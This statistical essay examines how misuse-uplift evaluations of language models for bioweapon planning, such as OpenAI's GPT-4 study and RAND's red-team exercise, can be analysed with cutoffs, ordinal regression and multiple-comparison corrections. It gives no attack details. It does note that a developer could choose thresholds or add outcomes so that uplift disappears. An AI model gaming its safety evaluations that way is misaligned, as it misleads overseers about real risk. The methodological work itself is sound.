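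Some data need two analyses. Another commenter asked Erik about trials of seizure or migraine treatments, in which many patients end up with no attacks. Erik replied that two separate processes may be at work, and that it can then make sense to compare the proportion of patients with no attacks and, separately, the number of attacks among the rest. A misuse researcher could similarly compare how many plans got past some basic obstacle and how good those plans were. The second comparison needs care because the model may change who gets past the obstacle, in which case the people being compared are no longer two randomly assigned groups.

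### When no plan passes

A cutoff can't show any difference between groups when nobody reaches it. Researchers call this a floor effect, which happens when a test is so hard that almost every result is at the bottom of the scale.

The RAND study of 15 teams, published in the same month as OpenAI's, shows how this can happen. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. The main comparison involved 12 teams. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two language models, labelled LLM A and LLM B. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

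Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 to 9. A score of 8 meant that a plan had no major flaws and was likely to succeed, and scores of 7 and above counted as satisfactory. The study combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score by multiplying them and taking the square root, so that a good score on one could not make up for a very poor score on the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37, whereas a simple average would have given it 2.88.

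The average viability score was 3.52 with the internet alone and 3.30 with a language model, a difference of 0.22 points (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored slightly higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored somewhat lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan was rated satisfactory. The highest score among all 15 teams was 5.24, from an extra team whose plan had skipped the experts' final round of discussion. That round lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

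Mouton and colleagues based their main result on average scores. If they had counted plans that scored 7 or more, they would have found 0 of 4 without a model and 0 of 8 with one, and the risk ratio, zero divided by zero, would have been undefined. That count would show that none of these teams produced a plan the experts thought would work, with or without the models of mid-2023. But it could not show whether the models helped. Even if a better model had added 1.7 points to every plan in the study, a very large gain on this scale, the pass rate would still have been zero in both groups.

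The scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, and they raise questions that would be lost if every plan were simply marked as a fail. The LLM A teams matched or beat the internet-only teams on operations in all four scenarios, but scored lower on biology in three of them. Perhaps the model helped with operations and hindered the biology. With only one team of each kind per scenario, this may easily be chance, and Mouton and colleagues thought that a team's makeup mattered more than whether it had a model. Walsh suggested also comparing why the plans failed, which even the full scores don't show.

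With only 12 teams, the RAND average is weak evidence too, even though it uses the full scale. Mouton and colleagues warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and that this distance could change as the models improved. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, argue that it has changed and that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security. They base their argument on case studies rather than a repeat of the team exercise. Repeating the exercise with the same scenarios and comparable judges would let researchers compare a new model's average with the old 3.30, and they could see improvement well before the first plan passed.

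## Whether the choice of cutoff changes the result

OpenAI explained why it worried about plans that score close to 10, but not why it set the cutoff at 8 instead of 7 or 9. Marcus called the cutoff arbitrary. Readers have good reason to doubt an effect that appears at one cutoff and vanishes at the next, so it matters that OpenAI also counted passes at 7, 9 and 10 and published the results in an appendix.

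### OpenAI's results from 7 to 10

OpenAI ran Barnard's test on each task, and also used a t-test and a Mann-Whitney test to compare how many of the five tasks each person passed. An expert who scored 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 would pass three tasks at a cutoff of 7, two at 8, one at 9 and none at 10.

The counts at cutoffs of 9 and 10 were of little use because so few plans outside the ideation task scored that high. For the same reason, a person's total at a cutoff of 9 mostly reflects how well they did at ideation.

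The results were similar at cutoffs of 7 and 8. Experts with GPT-4 passed more often, but the difference was not significant on any single task or in the totals, even though OpenAI considered the gains in the totals moderately large. Gains of that size can fail to reach significance when the groups are small. Researchers usually measure effect size in standard deviations, and many call half a standard deviation a medium effect. With 25 people in each group, the observed gap has to exceed about 0.47 standard deviations to be significant in even a single one-sided t-test at the 0.05 level.

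Moving the cutoff between 7 and 8 therefore did not change the conclusion. This is only mildly reassuring, because both counts use the same plans. Every plan that passes at 8 also passes at 7, so the counts differ only by the plans that scored exactly 7. If 20 percent of plans score at least 7 and 10 percent score at least 8, the two sets of pass-fail results have a correlation of about 0.67. Results that overlap this much will usually agree even if both are wrong.

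Marcus had a different worry, that nobody knows how a cutoff in the experiment relates to danger outside it. The participants worked alone for a few hours on an artificial exercise, while a real group could spend far longer, share the work and learn by trial and error. He argued that the counts should therefore not reassure anyone. If more time would raise everybody's score, someone who scored 6 in the experiment might reach 8 after another week, so researchers should look at lower cutoffs too.

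### "Four times more likely"

On the formulation task, 1 of the 25 experts with only the internet reached 8 (4 percent), compared with 4 of the 25 with GPT-4 (16 percent). Marcus wrote that one could read this as experts being "four times more likely to succeed" with the model, and was shocked that neither OpenAI nor the press had mentioned it.

The division is correct, but "succeed" is too strong, since only a 10 meant success. The ratio measures how often experts wrote plans that came close.

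The GPT-4 group's lead also depends on five people. Suppose that GPT-4 made no difference, so that the same five experts would have passed in either group. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick five people out of 50. In 316,250 of them exactly four of the five are in the GPT-4 group, and in another 53,130 all five are. Together these are 17 percent of the total, which is the p-value of 0.17 that Fisher's test gave earlier. Chance alone would therefore give the GPT-4 group a lead at least this large about one time in six.

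A confidence interval shows how uncertain the ratio is. It gives the range of true ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is

√(1/4 − 1/25 + 1/1 − 1/25) ≈ 1.08.

The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.73 to 3.51, which converts back to a 95 percent interval for the ratio of about 0.5 to 33. The approximation is rough with so few passes, but the data are compatible both with a model that halves the pass rate and with one that multiplies it by 33.

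Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/1, which represents the one expert who passed without GPT-4. The ratio would have been 2 if one more expert in that group had scored 8, and undefined (four divided by zero) if the one who passed had scored 7.

Marcus also had five tasks to choose from. Suppose GPT-4 gave no help and 10 percent of experts in both groups passed each task, which is the overall pass rate on formulation. If the tasks were independent, at least one of the five would show a ratio of 4 or more in about 22 percent of such studies, even leaving out tasks that nobody passed without the model.

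The true ratio could still be 4 or more. Marcus reported that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which is stronger evidence than a result on any one task, and he asked for a follow-up with more experts. The formulation result by itself is a reason to run that study, but it is a poor estimate of its results.

### A stricter cutoff gives a larger ratio

The ratio also depends on the cutoff, even in a study so large that chance hardly matters. The table shows what happens at different cutoffs if scores follow a bell curve and a model raises everyone's score by half a standard deviation.

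| Pass rate without the model | Pass rate with the model | Risk ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 1.4 | 19 |
| 20% | 37% | 1.8 | 17 |
| 10% | 22% | 2.2 | 12 |
| 4% | 11% | 2.6 | 7 |

As the cutoff gets stricter, the ratio rises and the difference in percentage points falls. A writer could use the last row to alarm people by reporting that the model makes a dangerous plan 2.6 times as likely, or to reassure them by reporting that it helps only 7 more people in every 100. Both statements are accurate, and so is the statement, based on the top row, that the same model makes a good plan 1.4 times as likely.

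The same conversion works on the formulation result. Taken at face value, a rise from 4 to 16 percent matches a shift of about 0.76 standard deviations. At a cutoff that half of the internet-only group reached, that shift would raise the pass rate from 50 to about 78 percent, a ratio of less than 1.6. The "four times more likely" ratio is therefore so large partly because of where OpenAI set the cutoff, although the shift itself would still be large if it were real.

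Reporting both pass rates is safer, since readers can then calculate both the difference and the ratio. The difference shows how many more people would reach the cutoff, which matters if the concern is the number of capable attackers. The ratio shows how the added risk compares with the risk the internet already creates. Readers can't convert one into the other without the starting rate.

A single cutoff can also suit one group of participants better than another. Stroke researchers have the same problem with the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Taylor-Rowan, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Assessment for Acute Stroke Trials*, note that a score of 3 may be a good outcome after major surgery for a severe stroke, while only 0 or 1 would be after a minor stroke. They conclude that the best cutoff varies with the patients and that the choice determines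 how many patients a trial needs. In the OpenAI study, Marcus noted that few students passed with a cutoff of 8. A comparison at that cutoff could show little about whether GPT-4 had helped the students, and a cutoff of 5 might have shown more.

### A stroke trial with two verdicts

Adjacent cutoffs gave the same result in OpenAI's study, but they don't always. In the ECASS II trial, doctors in Europe, Australia and New Zealand gave 800 stroke patients either alteplase, which dissolves blood clots, or a placebo (*Randomised double-blind placebo-controlled trial of thrombolytic therapy with intravenous alteplase*, 1998). The investigators had planned to count patients who scored 0 or 1 on the Rankin scale after 90 days. After seeing the results, they also counted those who scored from 0 to 2.

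| Scores that count as a good outcome | Alteplase (409 patients) | Placebo (391 patients) | Difference in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, as planned | 165 (40.3%) | 143 (36.6%) | 3.7 | 0.277 |
| 0 to 2, added afterwards | 222 (54.3%) | 180 (46.0%) | 8.3 | 0.024 |

The trial did not show a benefit by the planned count, but it did by the other. The two counts differ only in how they classify patients who scored exactly 2, of whom 57 received alteplase and 37 received placebo. The investigators kept to the planned count and wrote that the results did not confirm a statistical benefit, though they thought the trend deserved weight alongside earlier trials.

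Stingele and colleagues later reanalyzed the data without a cutoff, comparing the groups on the whole scale. They repeatedly drew random samples from the trial's own data to see how large a difference chance would produce, and got a p-value of 0.047, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The same trial had now produced p-values of 0.277, 0.024 and 0.047, depending only on how the data were summarized.

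Bath, Lees and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of the Primary Outcome in Acute Stroke Trials*, suggest that the investigators chose a poor cutoff because they had misjudged what kind of patients they would get. The most efficient cutoff often splits the patients in half, and the 0-to-2 count came closer to doing so. But that can explain only a little of the gap, because the planned cutoff kept about 62 percent of the information, by the measure used in the last section, and the 0-to-2 cutoff kept about 64 percent. The verdicts differed mainly because the alteplase group had so many patients at exactly 2, which might reflect how the drug works or might be luck.

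ECASS I, an earlier trial of the same drug, gives reason for caution about choosing the cutoff that worked best in one trial. Its planned comparison of medians found no significant benefit, but Bath and colleagues note that a count of patients who scored 0 or 1 did. In ECASS II, the same count showed no significant benefit. Across twelve trials of clot-dissolving drugs with a total of 4,342 patients, the two cutoffs gave similar estimates of the benefit, although the choice changed whether several individual trials appeared successful. The choice of cutoff is much more likely to change the result of a study of 100 people than that of a large collection of trials.

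### Choosing the cutoff after seeing the scores

Each additional cutoff a researcher tries raises the risk of a false positive. Suppose a large study tests a model that doesn't help, using cutoffs that 20 and 10 percent of plans reach. A one-sided test at either cutoff has a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If the researcher tries both and reports the stronger result, the risk rises to about 8 percent. It less than doubles because both tests use the same plans. With four cutoffs, which 50, 20, 10 and 4 percent of plans reach, the risk is about 15 percent. A reader who saw only the reported cutoff and its p-value would still assume the risk was 5 percent.

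Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994) warned about this practice in cancer research in a well-known paper, *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*. Researchers in that field usually divide patients by a measurement, such as the level of a protein in a tumor, and look for the cutoff that best separates patients who do well from those who do badly. This cutoff is on a predictor instead of an outcome, but searching for it creates the same problem. Royston and Altman warn that a cutoff chosen from the data leads to "serious bias".

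Searching for the best cutoff exaggerates the size of an effect as well as its significance, because the cutoff that looks best is often one where luck added to the real effect. *A simulation study of cross validation* found that choosing the best cutoff overestimated the relative risk by about 10 percent. Cross-validation, which chooses a cutoff on one part of the data and tests it on another, underestimated it by at most 5 percent. A study with 25 people per group has too little data to divide this way.

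*Outcome Measures in Acute Stroke Trials* (2000) reviewed 51 studies, of which only 21 showed a benefit on their planned main outcome. Several of the others showed a benefit when their investigators tried a different outcome or a different cutoff. Some of those treatments may have worked, but searching for positive results in this way will also produce false ones.

In a misuse study, a critic can look for the cutoff that makes a model seem most dangerous, and a developer can look for one at which the difference disappears. OpenAI did not report whether it chose the cutoff of 8 before it saw the scores, but it published the results at neighboring cutoffs, which makes either kind of search easier to spot.

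Researchers can also choose the cutoff in advance, as the E9 guideline advises for drug trials and Gupta and colleagues recommend for uplift studies. Gupta and colleagues set some of their own decision thresholds after discussions with experts and based others on how often known historical attack attempts had succeeded, though neither approach guarantees a good threshold.

### Using every cutoff at once

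Ordinal regression does not require researchers to choose a cutoff. The most common version, the proportional-odds model, uses odds, the number of plans that pass divided by the number that fail. If 22 plans pass and 44 fail, the odds of passing are 0.5.

Suppose 66 people write plans using only the internet, and another 66 use both the internet and an AI model. The table shows the results at three possible cutoffs.

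| Cutoff | Passes without the model | Passes with the model | Odds without | Odds with | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 of 66 | 44 of 66 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 22 of 66 | 33 of 66 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 6 of 66 | 11 of 66 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |

The risk ratio changes with the cutoff, as in the earlier table, but the model doubles the odds of passing at every cutoff. A single odds ratio of 2 therefore describes its effect on the whole scale.

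Real results are never this tidy. The proportional-odds model assumes that the true odds ratio is the same at every cutoff and that the observed ratios differ only by chance. For a scale from 1 to 10, it can be written as

log(odds of scoring k or more) = aₖ + b × x,

where k is any cutoff from 2 to 10, and x is 1 for people with the AI model and 0 for everyone else. The nine values of aₖ describe how hard it is to reach each score without the model. The single value b describes the effect of the model, and raising the number e to the power b turns it into the odds ratio. A computer tries different values of all ten numbers until it finds the set that makes the actual scores most probable. To test for significance, it repeats the search with b fixed at zero, which means no effect, and checks how much worse the fit becomes.

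The method does not assume equal steps between scores, because each cutoff has its own aₖ. It also uses a single test for the whole scale, so nobody can choose a cutoff for the result it gives.

Ordinal analysis can be much more sensitive than a single cutoff. In *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials?*, Bath, Gray and colleagues reanalyzed 55 treatment comparisons covering more than 54,000 patients. Ordinal regression found a significant effect in 25.9 percent of the comparisons, while a test of excellent outcomes against all others found one in 9.3 percent. The researchers had excluded treatments that appeared to have no effect, so most of the additional findings were probably real. *Efficiency gains resulting from the ordinal analysis of a functional outcome scale* reports that in SCAST, a large trial of a blood pressure drug after stroke, ordinal analysis was equivalent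 to more than doubling the number of patients.

Ordinal analysis can also reveal harm, which is closer to what a misuse study is meant to detect. A small trial of the stroke drug tirilazad looked neutral when its investigators used a cutoff, but an ordinal analysis of the same data indicated that the drug made patients worse. In the SCAST trial of another drug, candesartan, the ordinal analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.17 for a worse outcome with the drug, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.38.

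Ordinal regression would probably not have overturned OpenAI's result on any single task. When the model compares only two groups and includes no other information, a basic significance test for the proportional-odds model is essentially the Mann-Whitney test, which OpenAI had already run on the full scores. Ordinal regression would add an estimate of the effect's size, with an interval. It can also be extended to analyze all five tasks together, with terms for task difficulty and participant ability. Without the participant term, the model would count 250 plans by 50 experts as the work of 250 different experts and overstate the evidence. OpenAI published data files with the study, so outside researchers can fit such a model.

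### When one odds ratio is not enough

A constant odds ratio is a strong assumption, but researchers can check it. They can calculate the odds ratio separately at each cutoff and see whether the values are similar. They can also run a formal test of whether a model that allows a different odds ratio at each cutoff fits much better. If it does, the assumption is doubtful.

In ECASS II, the odds ratio for a good outcome was 1.17 at the planned cutoff and 1.39 at the other. If the true ratios were equal, a gap at least that large would appear about 7 percent of the time. The difference between the two results was therefore not significant at the 0.05 level, even though one result was significant and the other was not.

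The assumption held up fairly well in the stroke data, failing in only 8 of the 55 comparisons. Bath and colleagues add in their 2012 review that the formal tests may be oversensitive, because in a large trial they can flag departures too small to matter. But in a study with 25 people per group, the test has so little power that the assumption can be badly wrong and still pass.

*The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of blood pressure treatment in stroke patients, includes both kinds of check. Its main analysis is ordinal regression, with a formal test of the assumption, and it adds counts at two cutoffs named in advance. ECASS II had given conflicting results at these same two cutoffs.

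Bath and colleagues also describe treatments for which a cutoff works better. Alteplase helps patients across the whole scale but can cause bleeding in the brain, especially in severe strokes, so the harm is concentrated at one end. In ECASS II, 8.8 percent of patients on the drug had a symptomatic brain hemorrhage, versus 3.4 percent on placebo. Other treatments have most of their benefit at one point on the scale. Removing part of the skull to relieve pressure, for example, saves many patients from the worst outcomes but rarely leaves them free of disability. If researchers can predict where such a benefit will fall, a cutoff at that point is more efficient than ordinal regression.

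The same thing could happen with plan scores. In the earlier example with ten plans per group, model A turned poor plans into mediocre ones. Its odds ratio is 6 at a cutoff of 6 but 1 at a cutoff of 8. A single odds ratio for the whole scale would suggest that model A had made the best plans more common, when it had not.

Model B is a harder case because it produced more plans that passed but also more very bad ones. Its odds ratio is about 0.4 at a cutoff of 3, exactly 1 at a cutoff of 5, and 2.7 at a cutoff of 8. Ordinal regression would combine these into a single value slightly below 1, which would suggest that model B made people a little worse at writing plans. Like the average, that value would not show the increase in high-scoring plans.

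Researchers who use ordinal regression should therefore also publish the odds ratio at each cutoff, with its confidence interval. These intervals will be wide at high cutoffs. On OpenAI's formulation task, the odds ratio at a cutoff of 8 is about 4.6, with an approximate 95 percent interval from 0.5 to 44. An ordinal model could give a narrower interval there, but only by assuming that the effect was the same as at lower cutoffs, where there were more plans to compare.

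## One pooled test or many corrected ones

OpenAI's conclusion depended on how many tests it ran, but not on whether the cutoff was 7 or 8. OpenAI split the scores by task, corrected for the number of tests, and found nothing significant. In footnote C, it wrote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not adjusted for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant".

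Total accuracy presumably means each person's five accuracy scores added together. Testing that total is a pooled test, and it gives the same p-value as testing each person's average. The alternative is to run five per-task tests and correct for multiple comparisons.

### The missing details in footnote C

OpenAI's footnote gives no p-value and does not name the cohort. The sentence before it mentions the students' gain of 0.25 points and the experts' gain of 0.88, so "this difference" could mean either gain or the two cohorts combined. The Verge, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, took it to cover "all participants". Walsh wrote more broadly that "the results" would have been significant without the correction, though the footnote mentions only one total.

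The footnote probably describes the experts, or both cohorts together. A single test on groups of 25 requires a gain of 0.47 standard deviations. The experts' gain of 0.88 points reaches that if their average scores had a standard deviation below about 1.86 points, which is plausible on a 1-to-10 scale. The students' gain of 0.25 points reaches it only if their standard deviation was below 0.53 points, and people's averages rarely agree that closely. For both cohorts together, the limit is about 1.7 points.

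The missing p-value matters too. Suppose the experts' scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, so people who did well on one task tended to do somewhat better on the others. The gain of 0.88 points would then have a p-value of about 0.012. If the standard deviation were 2.5 points, the p-value would be about 0.033. Both are below 0.05, but only the first is below 0.025, which the FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives as the most widely used level for a one-sided test. OpenAI did not state which level it used.

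Marcus complained that OpenAI had reported neither the p-value nor the test. OpenAI named its tests in an appendix, but it did not report the p-value for total accuracy.

### The price of counting fifty tests

OpenAI also did not say how many tests its Bonferroni correction covered. The number would be 50 if the correction covered every comparison of averages, 25 if it was applied within each cohort, and 10 if it covered only the accuracy scores.

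For each number, the table shows what a single task needs to reach significance with 25 people per group. It assumes one-sided t-tests and a significance level of 0.05 before correction. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true gain of half a standard deviation.

| Tests counted | Level each test must reach | Smallest significant gain, in standard deviations | The same gain in points, if the standard deviation is 2 | Chance of detecting a true gain of 0.5 |
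|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.76 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 25 | 0.002 | 0.86 | 1.7 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.92 | 1.8 | 8% |

If OpenAI corrected for all 50 tests, GPT-4 had to raise the average score on a task by nearly two points for the gain to count as significant. A model that truly raised everyone's score by one point would reach significance on any given task about one time in twelve.

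The correction also makes a result on accuracy depend on what else the researchers measured. Five accuracy tests in one cohort would require a gain of about 0.68 standard deviations. Adding completeness, innovation, time and self-rated difficulty raises the requirement to 0.86, even though the time a person took has no bearing on whether the plan was accurate. A developer that measured more outcomes would make uplift harder to detect in any of them, whether or not it wanted to.

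### Why a total can be significant when no task is

Suppose a model raises scores by 0.4 standard deviations on each of five tasks, and the observed gains match that exactly. With 25 people per group, each task has a p-value of about 0.08, so none is significant even without a correction.

Averaging the five scores leaves the gain unchanged but reduces the differences between people, because someone who was unlucky on one task may be lucky on the next. If scores on different tasks have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of a person's average is

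√((1 + 4 × 0.3) / 5) ≈ 0.66

times that of a single score. The same gain is now 0.4 / 0.66, or about 0.6 standard deviations, and the p-value is about 0.02. To get equally strong evidence from one task, researchers would need about 57 people per group.

How much pooling lowers the p-value depends on how correlated each person's five scores are. If the scores were unrelated, the p-value would be about 0.001. At a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 0.04, and at 0.7 about 0.06. If each person's five scores were identical, the extra tasks would add no information and the p-value would stay at 0.08.

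Counting the 250 plans as the work of 250 people would lower the p-value in this example from the correct 0.02 to about 0.001. Averaging each person's scores before running the test avoids this mistake. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) warns of the same mistake in an experiment where three language models reviewed the same 465 code changes. Pooling the models' results would triple the apparent sample size but add far less information than tripling the number of code changes, because a change that is hard for one model to review tends to be hard for the others.

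### One obvious question or many

Marcus argued that OpenAI should not have used a Bonferroni correction. He wrote that the method guards against "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist makes many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reports whichever looks interesting. OpenAI had an obvious question from the start, whether access to a language model makes people more accurate. He called the correction the reverse of p-hacking, the practice of running many tests until one makes a weak result look significant.

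Marcus quoted a review that said researchers should not apply the correction "routinely", probably Armstrong's survey of eye research, *When to use the Bonferroni correction* (2014). The survey recommends considering the correction when avoiding a false positive is imperative, or when researchers run many tests without preplanned hypotheses. OpenAI did run many tests, but it thought missing a real risk could do far more harm than a false alarm. The review's advice therefore gives Marcus some support but does not settle the matter.

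Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, rejects much of the reasoning behind such advice. Frane finds no scientific basis for exempting a test from correction because it was planned in advance, though many researchers believe in this exemption and several textbooks recommend it. A researcher who plans 20 tests of a useless drug will get about as many false positives as one who improvises them. A researcher can also draw a conclusion about each test that remains significant after a Bonferroni correction, and Frane criticizes Armstrong's review for repeating the claim that the correction can show only that some effect exists somewhere.

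Frane also isn't persuaded by the objection that corrections make real effects harder to find, since any stricter standard does that and the proper remedy is a larger sample. In a misuse study, however, a larger sample exposes more people to dangerous information. When researchers can't recruit enough people, Frane would have them wait for a bigger study to confirm the trend before drawing firm conclusions. OpenAI did roughly this when it described the gain among its experts as inconclusive but worth following up.

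The best reason to correct the result in footnote C is that OpenAI did not publicly name total accuracy as its main outcome beforehand. It announced five outcomes, and accuracy looks like the obvious main one partly because it showed the largest gain. If completeness had risen by two points and accuracy had not moved, a critic could reasonably have said that the practical details mattered most. Frane calculates that if any one of five roughly independent outcomes could count as a success, a useless treatment would succeed about 23 percent of the time.

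In an earlier draft of its guidance, quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people in drug regulation, the FDA considered analyses chosen after a trial fails useful for suggesting hypotheses but not definitive, partly because a desire for success can influence the choice. OpenAI had no such motive to single out total accuracy, since the result made its own product look more dangerous. That makes the footnote more credible than a drug company's new analysis of a failed trial, but the result could still be due to chance.

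Marcus and Frane disagree less than they seem to. Frane doubts that any competent statistician would correct a study's main test for a set of descriptive follow-up tests. If OpenAI had named the experts' total accuracy as its main outcome before collecting the data, it could have tested that total at the full 0.05 level and treated the individual tasks as detail. Marcus asked for a follow-up study with "a single preregistered test", which means publishing the choice of test in advance.

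A reader of the existing study might choose a smaller correction. Counting one total for each cohort makes two tests, each needing a p-value below 0.025. In the earlier example, the experts' gain would be significant at that threshold if scores on each task had a standard deviation of 2 points, but not if it were 2.5. Counting a total for every outcome in both cohorts makes ten tests, each with a threshold of 0.005, and the gain would not be significant at either standard deviation.

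Anyone with OpenAI's data files could find the actual p-value in a few minutes, but nobody appears to have published a reanalysis that uses them. Marcus's essay contains no new calculation from the raw data, though some later accounts call it a reanalysis. His statement that a simple t-test would be significant relies on footnote C. He also quoted a colleague who, after reading a draft of the essay, predicted that an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares groups after adjusting for differences in other variables, would "almost certainly" show a "massively significant" effect.

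### Five out of five, and nine out of ten

Marcus also made an argument that does not depend on footnote C. On all five tasks, more experts reached the cutoff of 8 with GPT-4 than without it. Five coin flips all land tails about 3 percent of the time (1 in 32), so he considered the pattern significant "even by that crude measure".

The calculation treats the five tasks as independent, but the same 50 experts did all of them. If chance put several unusually able people in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on every task. If the differences between groups had a correlation of 0.3 across tasks, the group with a useless model would lead on all five about one time in ten.

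Unlike coin flips, counts can also tie, which works in Marcus's favor. If 10 percent of plans pass in each group, two groups of 25 will tie on a task about 19 percent of the time, so the GPT-4 group will lead outright only about 40 percent of the time. It would lead on all five independent tasks in only about one study in 90. The two errors have opposite effects, so 1 in 32 may happen to be roughly right.

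Marcus's colleague similarly noted that 9 of 10 comparisons (apparently five tasks in each of two cohorts) went the same way. Ten coin flips produce nine or more tails about 1.1 percent of the time. If the tasks within each cohort have a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to about 5 percent. That is still borderline evidence that GPT-4 helped, but it is far from "massively significant".

Both arguments also lose information, much as a cutoff does. A lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 2 points, because only the sign of the difference matters. The average over the five tasks uses the size of each lead and is usually a better test.

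Researchers can still use the direction of an effect if they commit to doing so beforehand. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* reports that its sample was too small to guarantee a significant result for each of its three models. Before seeing the results, the researchers therefore registered as their main hypothesis that the effect would have the same direction in all three.

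### Full scores and passes, separately and together

OpenAI tested both full scores and passes, by task and over all five tasks, which makes four kinds of test.

| | Each task separately | All five tasks together |
|---|---|---|
| Full scores | Not significant after correction | Significant if it had been the only test |
| Passes at a cutoff of 7 or 8 | Not significant | Not significant, but moderately large gains for experts |

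Only the pooled test on full scores gave a result that OpenAI called significant. Both results in the right-hand column come from the same plans and combine all five tasks. They differ in whether OpenAI converted the scores to pass or fail before adding them up, which suggests that the cutoff removed the signal.

The example with a gain of 0.4 standard deviations shows how this can happen. If 10 percent of internet-only plans reach the cutoff, the model would raise the pass rate to about 19 percent. A single task would then have a p-value of roughly 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the full scores. Each person would pass an average of 0.5 tasks without the model and about 0.95 with it. A t-test on the number of passes would give a p-value of about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for the average of the full scores. The example matches OpenAI's pattern, with one significant result out of four, even though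 the model helped equally on every task.

If researchers repeated such a study many times, they would get a significant result about two thirds of the time using the full scores and a little under half the time using pass-or-fail results. Pooling recovers only some of the power that a cutoff loses.

OpenAI's results do not prove that this happened. The two p-values could be 0.04 and 0.06, and a gap that small between analyses of the same data means little. OpenAI also did not say whether it had corrected the pooled tests on passes. If it had, part of the difference would come from the correction rather than the cutoff.

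Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 mostly improved weak plans, like model A in the earlier example, which would raise the total but barely change the number of passes. The moderately large gains in passes make this less likely but don't rule it out. The data files would show where on the scale the experts gained.

### What a total can hide

A pooled test works best when a model helps by a similar amount on every task. Suppose it raises scores by 0.9 standard deviations on one task and does nothing on the other four. The p-value for that task would be about 0.0013, low enough to stay significant after a correction for 25 tests. Averaged over all five tasks, the gain is 0.18 standard deviations of a single score, and the p-value rises to about 0.17. If that task is the stage where most attackers get stuck, the pooled test would miss the most important result in the study.

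Opposite effects can cancel out completely in a pooled score. If a model gives good advice about one stage and misleading advice about another, the total may not change, though an attacker who ignored the bad advice would still benefit. In the later study of novices by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, Scale AI reports that people with language models beat the internet-only group on nearly all tasks, but not on one virology test. Everyone who took that test had received a key reference paper, which probably left less for a model to add. A single average over all the tests would have hidden that exception.

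Pooling different outcomes is harder to justify than pooling tasks. Marcus's colleague proposed a weighted sum of "the five dependent variables". If that meant the five tasks, the sum would be close to total accuracy. If it meant OpenAI's five outcomes, somebody would have to decide how many minutes saved are worth one point of accuracy. GPT-4 had little effect on innovation, time or difficulty, so including them would probably dilute the gain. Pooling also requires scoring every measure in the same direction. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of how software interfaces affect AI agents, did this by making a positive number always mean improvement.

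Pooling the two cohorts raises a different problem, because they used different versions of GPT-4. Averaging the experts' gain of 0.88 points and the students' 0.25 gives about 0.57, which isn't the gain with either the research-only version or the standard one. If footnote C covers both cohorts together, it shows that access to some version of GPT-4 helped some participants, but not which participants or which version.

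### Alternatives to Bonferroni

Researchers have options between testing one total and running 50 corrected tests. One is Holm's method, a simple improvement on Bonferroni that *Callability Is Not Operability* used for its seven main comparisons. A researcher lists the p-values from smallest to largest. With five tests, the smallest must be at most 0.05 / 5, or 0.01, as with Bonferroni. If it passes, the next must be at most 0.05 / 4, then 0.05 / 3, and so on until one fails.

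For p-values of 0.008, 0.012, 0.015, 0.02 and 0.30, one result is significant under Bonferroni and four are under Holm. Both methods limit the chance of any false positive to 5 percent, so Holm is the better choice whenever Bonferroni is an option. Holm would not have made any of OpenAI's results significant, though, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's and none of them passed it.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, rather than the chance of getting even one false positive. *Callability Is Not Operability* used it for secondary comparisons between models. Frane accepts it for some purposes but does not consider it a general substitute for the stricter methods. Neither it nor the stricter methods would find a significant result in the example where all five p-values are 0.08, because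 the evidence from each task is too weak by itself. Only an analysis that combines the tasks can detect such an effect.

Researchers can also plan the order of their tests, as the FDA guidance describes. In a fixed sequence, they test the most important outcome at the full significance level and move on to the next only if the result is significant. A misuse study could test the experts' total accuracy first and, only if that result is significant, test the separate tasks using Holm's method. Correcting for the separate tasks then doesn't weaken the main test, but a study that followed this order strictly would miss a model that helped greatly on one task and not at all on the others.

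A global test can also look for that kind of effect. It checks whether the data are consistent with a model that has no effect on any task. One version works like the six-person example at the start. Thousands of times, a computer randomly reassigns the 50 experts to two groups, keeping each person's five scores together, and records the largest gap on any task. The result is significant if the largest gap in the real study exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled ones. Unlike Bonferroni, this method accounts for the correlation between tasks. But with a moderate correlation and only five tasks, the gain in power is small.

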